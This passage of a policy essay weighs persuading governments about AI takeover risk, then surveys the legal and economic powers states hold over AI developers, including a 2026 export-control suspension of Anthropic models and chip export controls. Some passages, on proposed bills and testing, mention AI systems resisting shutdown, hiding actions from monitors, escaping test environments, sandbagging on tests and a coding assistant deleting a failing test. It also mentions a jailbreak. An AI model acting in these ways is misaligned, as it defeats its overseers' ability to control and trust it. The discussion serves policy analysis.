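Early rules could also entrench a mistaken idea of the problem. Segerie attributes this view to Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously. Segerie says Ball thinks that a bias towards action produces bad rules that are hard to undo, and that the US government is incompetent and self-serving enough to make light regulation safer. Segerie replies that their real disagreement is about the size of the danger. He argues that if the chance of a takeover is about even, doing nothing is far riskier than a bad rule, but this does not follow if the bad rule makes a takeover more likely.

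Séb Krier similarly complained that Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the opposite was true. A reader of Segerie's post gave a more specific example of how a rule could become outdated, noting that many current tests examine a model that has finished training and would miss dangers in one that kept learning after release. Segerie agreed that such models would probably break many of today's tests. A law that required particular tests could therefore leave companies running the wrong ones, while a law that required disclosure and let a regulator update the tests would be easier to correct.

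### Alarm without a request

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raises another problem in his essay *On Pessimization*. As Segerie summarises it, people who spread alarm without concrete proposals can bring about what they fear, because their listeners put their energy into racing or founding new laboratories. The standard example is OpenAI, which shows that fear of AI can lead people to build it. But OpenAI's founders were private individuals who could start a company on their own. An alarmed legislator has other options, such as writing a bill.

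Segerie partly agrees with Ngo and says that advocates now have plenty to ask for, including support for enforcing the EU's code of practice for advanced AI. He wants them to agree on a few demands. His model is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which united hundreds of organisations behind a ban and won the Nobel Peace Prize. The ban became a treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it, which is a discouraging precedent for plans that need the United States and China.

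A request without an explanation has a weakness too. Segerie says that if officials adopt a recommendation without understanding the reasons for it, nobody will defend it once it becomes inconvenient. For example, an official who agreed to fund a testing institute to promote innovation may close it when companies say that testing slows them down. Ngo's objection is therefore a reason to present the danger and the request together, but only a weak reason to keep quiet about the danger.

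### Too much power in one place

Persuading a state could reduce the risk that AI takes over while raising the risk that a small group of people does. A government with sole control of obedient, highly capable AI would no longer need the soldiers, police and civil servants who can now refuse its orders. It could watch everyone and be almost impossible to remove.

Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A and D count only the risk of takeover by AI. A government could lower that risk and still leave its citizens worse off.

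Plan A's supporters say they designed it with this in mind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses the fear that trying the plan would destroy things its writer cared about. A Plan A co-author replied under that critique that the plan would let more companies in more countries have frontier AI, and would let the public see more of what they were doing. This is a fair defence of this particular plan, but a government that recognises the importance of AGI can take the powers the plan describes and ignore its provisions for openness, and advocates would have no way to stop it.

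Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that an agreement would depend on both countries remaining convinced that rapid progress was too dangerous, although presidents change and public support may fade. If the agreement collapsed after years of building data centres, the race that followed could be faster than today's. *Plan A by AI 2040* offers a more hopeful view, suggesting that AI will get better at detecting violations over time, but it acknowledges that this help would be weak at the start, when the agreement would need it most.

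### A break-even calculation

A small calculation can show how these objections fit together. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that the risk of an AI takeover is 45 per cent if nobody persuades the government. It falls to 19 per cent if a persuaded government acts cautiously and rises to 55 per cent if it races. The first two figures are Greenblatt's, as Segerie reports them, and the third is invented. If *p* is the chance that a persuaded government is cautious, the risk after persuasion is

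19*p* + 55(1 − *p*) per cent.

This is below 45 per cent when *p* is greater than (55 − 45) / (55 − 19), or about 28 per cent. Persuasion would then be worthwhile even if racing were more than twice as likely as caution.

| Risk without persuasion | Risk if the state is cautious | Risk if the state races | Caution must be likelier than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 19% | 50% | 16% |
| 45% | 19% | 55% | 28% |
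| 45% | 19% | 65% | 43% |
| 45% | 19% | 75% | 54% |
| 45% | 7% | 55% | 21% |
| 45% | 35% | 55% | 50% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the invented figure. People who think the world is already racing about as fast as it can will put the figure near 50 per cent and find persuasion attractive. Those who expect a government crash programme to be much worse than the present competition will put it at 65 or 75 per cent.

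The 19 per cent figure is also doubtful because it is the estimated risk under an agreement between great powers, which one government's caution may not produce. If the United States slowed down alone, the risk might fall only to 35 per cent, and caution would have to be as likely as racing for persuasion to break even. An agreement might also break down. If the 19 per cent does not allow for this, and a quarter of agreements end in a race, the average risk after a cautious start is 28 per cent and the break-even point rises to 37 per cent.

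Most officials who hear a briefing will probably do nothing, which makes persuasion less valuable but not harmful. If a campaign had a 70 per cent chance of changing nothing, a 10 per cent chance of producing caution and a 20 per cent chance of starting a race, it would lower the risk from 45 to 44.4 per cent. Spending the same money on research might lower it at least as much.

The overall level of danger matters less than Segerie's answer to Ball suggests. Someone who thinks the risk is only 10 per cent, and scales the other two figures down to match, gets the same break-even point of 28 per cent. The level starts to matter when government involvement causes harms that do not shrink with the danger, such as abuse of power or lost medical advances. Suppose these harms are as bad as 5 extra percentage points of takeover risk, whichever way the government acts. The break-even point is then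 42 per cent for a starting risk of 45 per cent, and 90 per cent for a starting risk of 10 per cent. Two people who agree about how officials would behave can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to brief them.

### What would change people's minds

The case for persuading governments weakens if officials who have heard about loss of control mostly respond by funding a national AGI project. It also weakens if regulators ignore clear breaches of existing rules, since Segerie's argument depends on enforcement. And if companies adopted most of the known safety measures without legal pressure, there would be less reason to involve governments.

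Sceptics should reconsider if politicians who learn about loss of control accept restrictions that require their own country to give something up. Rules that also applied to armies and intelligence agencies would address much of the worry about exemptions, and an agreement that stayed in force after a change of president would address part of Forethought's objection.

A direct test would randomly assign officials to one of two briefings, one only on how powerful AI may become and the other on why its developers may be unable to control it. Researchers could then compare how many in each group went on to support limits on AI and how many asked for more money to build it.

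## The legal powers states hold over AI developers

Even after researchers persuade an official, the official needs a law to act under. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd lists American laws the government could use, including export rules, classification and the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote these laws with steel, missiles and foreign spies in mind, and each covers only part of what an AI developer does. They make it fairly easy for the federal government to restrict who may use a model or to stop buying it, but none clearly lets the government order a company to stop training one.

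| Power | Who can use it, and when | What the government can do | How a developer could fight it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | The president, usually through a department, to promote national defence | Make a company fill government orders first, and allocate scarce goods and services | Argue in court that the order goes beyond the act |
| Defense Production Act: information | The president, usually through the Commerce Department, to study industry's capacity | Demand records and answers | Challenge the scope of the demand |
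| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Block or regulate dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Sue, for example because the order covers exempt "informational materials" |
| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department, on national security or foreign policy grounds | Require a licence before software or know-how reaches a foreign country or person | Apply for a licence, or bring a constitutional claim; ordinary judicial review of agency decisions does not apply |
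| Supply-chain laws | The Secretary of War and, under one of the two laws, other agency heads, after finding a supply-chain risk | Keep a supplier's products out of government systems and contractors' government work | Petition a federal appeals court or sue in a district court, depending on the law |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The patent office, at a defence agency's request, after someone applies for a patent | Withhold the patent and forbid disclosure | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation |
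| Classification | Authorised officials, for information the government owns, produces or controls | Restrict the information to people with clearances | Turn down the government work that brings the restriction |

### Orders to supply and orders to report

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and Congress has to renew its main powers periodically. A priority order under the Act works best for something a company already sells. For instance, a department could use one to get cloud computing ahead of other customers, who would then have to wait longer.

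Making a company retrain a model without its safety restrictions would be harder. Commerce's rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its usual terms of sale, though Commerce can direct otherwise. Amodei said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to remove Anthropic's restrictions. The Pentagon relied on procurement law instead, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act allows this.

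In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information power to make companies report any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They had to hand over the results of safety tests and describe how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it never completed the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

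A president can obtain safety results from developers without a new law, and the next president can end the arrangement with a signature. Biden's requirement that developers report these results also had a questionable legal basis. Congress granted the underlying power so that presidents could study whether industry can meet defence needs, and a standing duty to report on AI safety stretches that purpose. Biden's officials set the reporting threshold in computing operations, which are easy to count but a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing. Researchers could supply a better trigger, such as a score on a test for a specific dangerous ability.

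The president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act are broader but depend on a foreign connection. A president could use them to block an overseas investor or customer, but they do not clearly allow a president to stop an American company from training a model at home for Americans. In 2020 federal judges relied on the act's exemption for informational materials to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges will be slow to find new powers in it.

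### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

US export law covers sharing technology as well as shipping goods. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats that as an export to the colleague's country. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

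Commerce can also privately inform a single company that a particular activity needs a licence. It has done so fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. In June 2026, Commerce applied export controls to two AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

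Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It had to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards removed, and was available to fewer customers. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Anthropic publicly objected to the order.

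The reason for the order is less certain. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards, which apparently consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has a product to defend, and the government published no evidence against which to check its account.

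The order also had a doubtful legal basis. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce cited a provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and referred to military-intelligence uses without saying which ones the models made possible. Anthropic could plausibly have relied on an exception for software already widely available, according to the essay.

That defence has a weakness, since Anthropic's customers could use Fable but not download it. The same fact is also a problem for the government, because export law governs transfers of technology, and it is hard to say what Anthropic transferred to a customer who only typed questions and read the answers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of these laws to the mere use of a model.

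The under secretary in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to new models. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the executive order expressly ruled out reading its provisions as authority for compulsory licensing. That clause applied only to the executive order and did not change export law.

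Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (Anthropic notice, reproduced in Willison 2026), and customers began to regain access the next day.

An official in this position has to decide whether a jailbreak gives access to most of a model's dangerous abilities or only one narrow use, and whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Outside researchers could answer both questions within days if they had an agreed test and access to the model. Such a test would have made the order much easier to defend or challenge, though it might not have prevented it.

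### Anthropic's refusal and the supply-chain laws

The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic has tested the government's powers more fully, because it reached the courts. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to lift its limits on using its model Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

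Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later an official ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using them in department work, though both could still do business with Anthropic elsewhere.

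Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that a supplier openly enforcing its contract did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). She permanently barred the government from using the designation under that statute.

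The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under this law. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. Claude had refused some requests from government users. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

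The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the exclusion was still in force.

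Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the majority's reading now applies to developers. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a department decides that those refusals endanger its work, it can argue that the training is a supply-chain risk. The ruling does not make every safety measure suspect, since the majority also relied on actual refusals and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed a particular operation abroad. But it gives companies that sell to the military a reason to leave restrictions out.

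Officials applying this law have to judge how often a model will refuse a legitimate order and whether its maker can change it after delivery. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude once it was in use, but the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Researchers could measure refusals on realistic military tasks and check that a delivered copy stays the same. These tests would help officials predict the model's behaviour, but they would not satisfy an official who objects to a supplier setting any limits.

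### Secrecy

Classification covers less of a private laboratory's work than Herd's list suggests. Under the executive order that governs it, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They cannot, on their own authority, classify a training method that a company develops with its own money and computers. They gain that power through contracts, so a developer that takes on classified work agrees to some of the restrictions. A president could rewrite the order to cover private research, but the company would have good grounds to sue.

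The Invention Secrecy Act covers private work, but only once someone applies for a patent. Developers can avoid it by keeping their best methods as trade secrets. The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest, because it treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Officials could use it against a model that outputs nuclear weapon designs, but not against AI research in general.

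Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but the nuclear precedent suggests it would be hard to enforce. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case a few months later after similar information appeared elsewhere.

Before keeping a paper secret, an official ought to know whether it would help an attacker more than it would help people trying to make AI safe. Researchers could sort their own methods by this test in advance.

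### Constitutional limits

The main case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. Courts still use the scheme Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

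A valid priority order under the Defense Production Act would fall in Jackson's strongest category. A president's seizure of a laboratory's weights and data centres by decree would probably fall in the weakest, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Congress could restore that power, but the Fifth Amendment would still require fair compensation, and compensating companies of this size would be very expensive.

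The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* within two months of Truman's order, which is fast for a court but might not be fast enough for an AI company. The owners of a steel mill can get it back, but a government that has copied a model's weights still has them after losing the case.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits the government, though it is unclear how far. In *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code is a form of speech. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, so courts may protect weights less. Research papers have firmer protection. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court held that it had not met the heavy burden required to block publication.

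Judges defer more to the government when Congress has legislated on a security threat. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States. Congress had passed that law after its own inquiries into the threat. A restriction on AI with that kind of backing would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one imposed by a letter from a single department.

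### Laws that are already about AI

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at developers of advanced models. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have followed its example, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

| Law | What developers must do | What officials can do |
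| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Collect the reports, and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Collect reports through a new state office, and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
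| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and report critical incidents, as in California | Receive the incident reports |
| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Document the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Demand documents, test the model, require safety measures, restrict or recall it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

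The American state laws mostly give officials information and let them punish companies that withhold it. The California and New York laws do not require approval before a release, so a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it may not have broken any rule. Researchers can still use the published plans to check whether a company's tests could detect the dangers it describes.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can examine a model, including its source code, if the company's documents are inadequate or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal warning about a model, which gives researchers on the panel an official way to start an investigation. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company has a right to be heard before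 the Commission fines it, and can appeal to the EU's courts.

Before recalling a model, the official must judge whether it poses a serious risk at EU level. The act presumes that the stricter duties apply to a model if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but that threshold is little help in deciding on a recall. The Commission would need evidence that the particular model can do a particular kind of harm, and that milder measures would not be enough. The act does not apply to AI that developers supply exclusively for military or national security purposes. It also covers only models on the European market, so an American developer could respond to a recall by continuing its work at home.

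### Powers that Congress is considering

Three federal bills would give American officials powers over the models themselves. All three were still proposals in mid-November 2026.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill that reached the Energy and Commerce Committee in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that had escaped control.

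The Secretary could begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. During that period, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold one and justify the order with adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts. The company could ask a federal court to set a final order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

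The bill is meant to prevent another improvised shutdown by making this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have stopped the Fable order, because Commerce gave national security grounds for limiting foreign access and could argue that these are separate from catastrophic risk. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

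Researchers could do a lot for this bill before any emergency. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, he must normally apply them before making a finding, but the bill does not require him to publish any. The bill also counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident that developers must report, but does not define the phrase. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* takes it to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, and points out that the government would learn about many small incidents but could act only on very large dangers. Researchers could help officials recognize when a small incident is a sign of a large danger. Some would have a formal role, because the biggest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

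The bill would preempt the state laws, which is a drawback for people who favour them. Federal law would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Secretary would first have to determine that an incident had happened, so this power would come later than the one in the FRONTIER Act. The incident could be an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48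 hours and petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying the order could cost $20 million a day.

The most difficult trigger is "loss of control", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A literal reading could include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished. The Secretary could respond only in proportion to the incident, so a shutdown would be unlikely, but officials would still need to distinguish an ordinary fault from a system working against its operators. Researchers could examine the system's records, try to reproduce the behaviour, and test whether it happens more often when the system appears to think nobody is watching. A test for hidden intentions would directly help officials make this distinction.

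The bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing. If a system escaped from a test and damaged real computers, officials would have to decide whether the test was still going on. The bill does not clearly apply to models that a company uses only internally, and some researchers expect the worst dangers to appear first in those models.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

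These criteria describe abilities that researchers can test, so they are more practical than asking whether a machine is cleverer than people. But they are far less demanding than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A ban on models that meet any one criterion might cover models already on sale, since AI already helps programmers write the software used in AI research. But waiting to ban a model until it meets every criterion might be too late. Officials would need to know how much faster research has to become, and how reliably a model has to resist shutdown, to meet the criteria. Researchers could propose numbers for both and publish the tests behind them. They would also have to deal with models that detect a test and perform below their ability.

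## The economic levers: chips, money, power and public contracts

Officials can enforce a limit on a company's chips just by counting them, while enforcing a ban on a dangerous ability requires a test that detects it. Developers also depend on electricity, building permits, investors and customers, all of which a state can help to supply or withhold. Governments have mostly used these levers to get ahead of other countries or to answer complaints at home. This use has changed where developers build, how fast and at what cost, but has done little to make them more careful.

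### Why chips are the easiest input to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses enough electricity for outsiders to notice. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, which people can't simply copy as they can data, algorithms and trained models. Officials can also measure computing power and write a specific amount into law.

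Few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies, so a government could restrict both developers through those companies.

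Biden's 2023 reporting order and California's SB 53 both use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40 per cent of that. The run then takes

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds.

A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the company needs about 29,000 chips. The chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw roughly 40 megawatts. A company willing to wait a year would need about 8,000 chips, and one with chips 2.5 times as fast could finish in 100 days with 12,000. Officials can therefore count chips to estimate what a company could train, but they also need to know how long the chips have been running.

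### American chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires a licence to send chips above its technical limits to restricted countries. Since 2022 BIS has refused licences for the fastest chips to China by default, with some exceptions, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The rules also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC.

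The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping connection speed as a test, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch resales, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly but moves data in and out of memory quickly, which makes it good at running trained models. China bought about 1.5 million of them.

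In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted companies (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The abandoned rule on model weights, issued a month later, would also have required licences for chip exports worldwide and capped exports to many countries. BIS required licences for exports of the H20 chip in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted imports of the chip.

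In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The resulting rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Exporters must have the chips tested in the United States and certify that American buyers have enough. Esposito and Sergi's *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (2026) reports that shipments to China may not exceed half of American sales, and that the Treasury collects 25 per cent. Officials hoped the sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

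By May 2026 Commerce had approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had arrived by then, and that in July a Commerce official told Congress very few had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s. The Chinese government had reportedly told companies it would allow purchases only in exceptional cases, so Chinese restrictions were an obstacle as well as American licensing.

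Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that in November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence when a data centre anywhere provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule applies far below frontier scale.

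Within days, the rule led Samsung and TSMC to halt some shipments to Chinese customers and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to cancel a $150 million lease, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had urged Congress to pass a law covering it.

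According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or another safeguard against diversion. The Match Act would have the United States negotiate with allies about chipmaking equipment and then apply its own restrictions to their companies. The White House had not endorsed the bills, though it had added provisions on overseas data centres to one of them, according to *US lawmakers push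 for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* cites China's military modernisation as the reason for these controls. They were never meant to make AI developers test their models or report accidents.

### What the controls did to Chinese computing power

Analysts convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" according to their rated speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the total in two ways. One was to add up the chips reported missing in indictments and the press, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For this adjustment, they guessed that the authorities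 and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The other was to multiply the number of dealers in China by what each might sell.

ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both draw on an earlier model by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, so they aren't fully independent. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced a single case. Customs records are a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

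ChinaTalk also estimated the total computing power available to Chinese companies, in H100-equivalents.

| Source of chips | Estimate | 90 per cent range | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data, mostly for models designed for China |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | The CNAS model, extended to 2025 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and rated speeds |
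| Rented in other countries | 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centres, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A colleague reached nearly the same total by working backwards from what Chinese models would need. The largest row is also the least certain, and it suggests the controls moved a lot of Chinese computing abroad without preventing it. Distance doesn't seem to make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, because the chips in a run mainly need fast connections to one another. A reader raised this objection to ChinaTalk, which had thought distance would be a problem.

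China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* argues that Western estimates miss much of China's capacity, citing an official figure of 1,882 exaflops, which equals about 1.9 million chips each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The chips inside China in ChinaTalk's table total 1.8 million, so the official figure may not be evidence of a hidden stock, although this depends on which kind of operation the officials counted.

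The controls have probably had their clearest effect on Chinese manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The controls cover both high-bandwidth memory, which is Huawei's main shortage, and the best lithography machines, which its manufacturing partner cannot buy. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. But an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 879,000 H200s that Commerce approved for China would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the year. A change in licensing policy could therefore undo much of what the equipment controls achieve.

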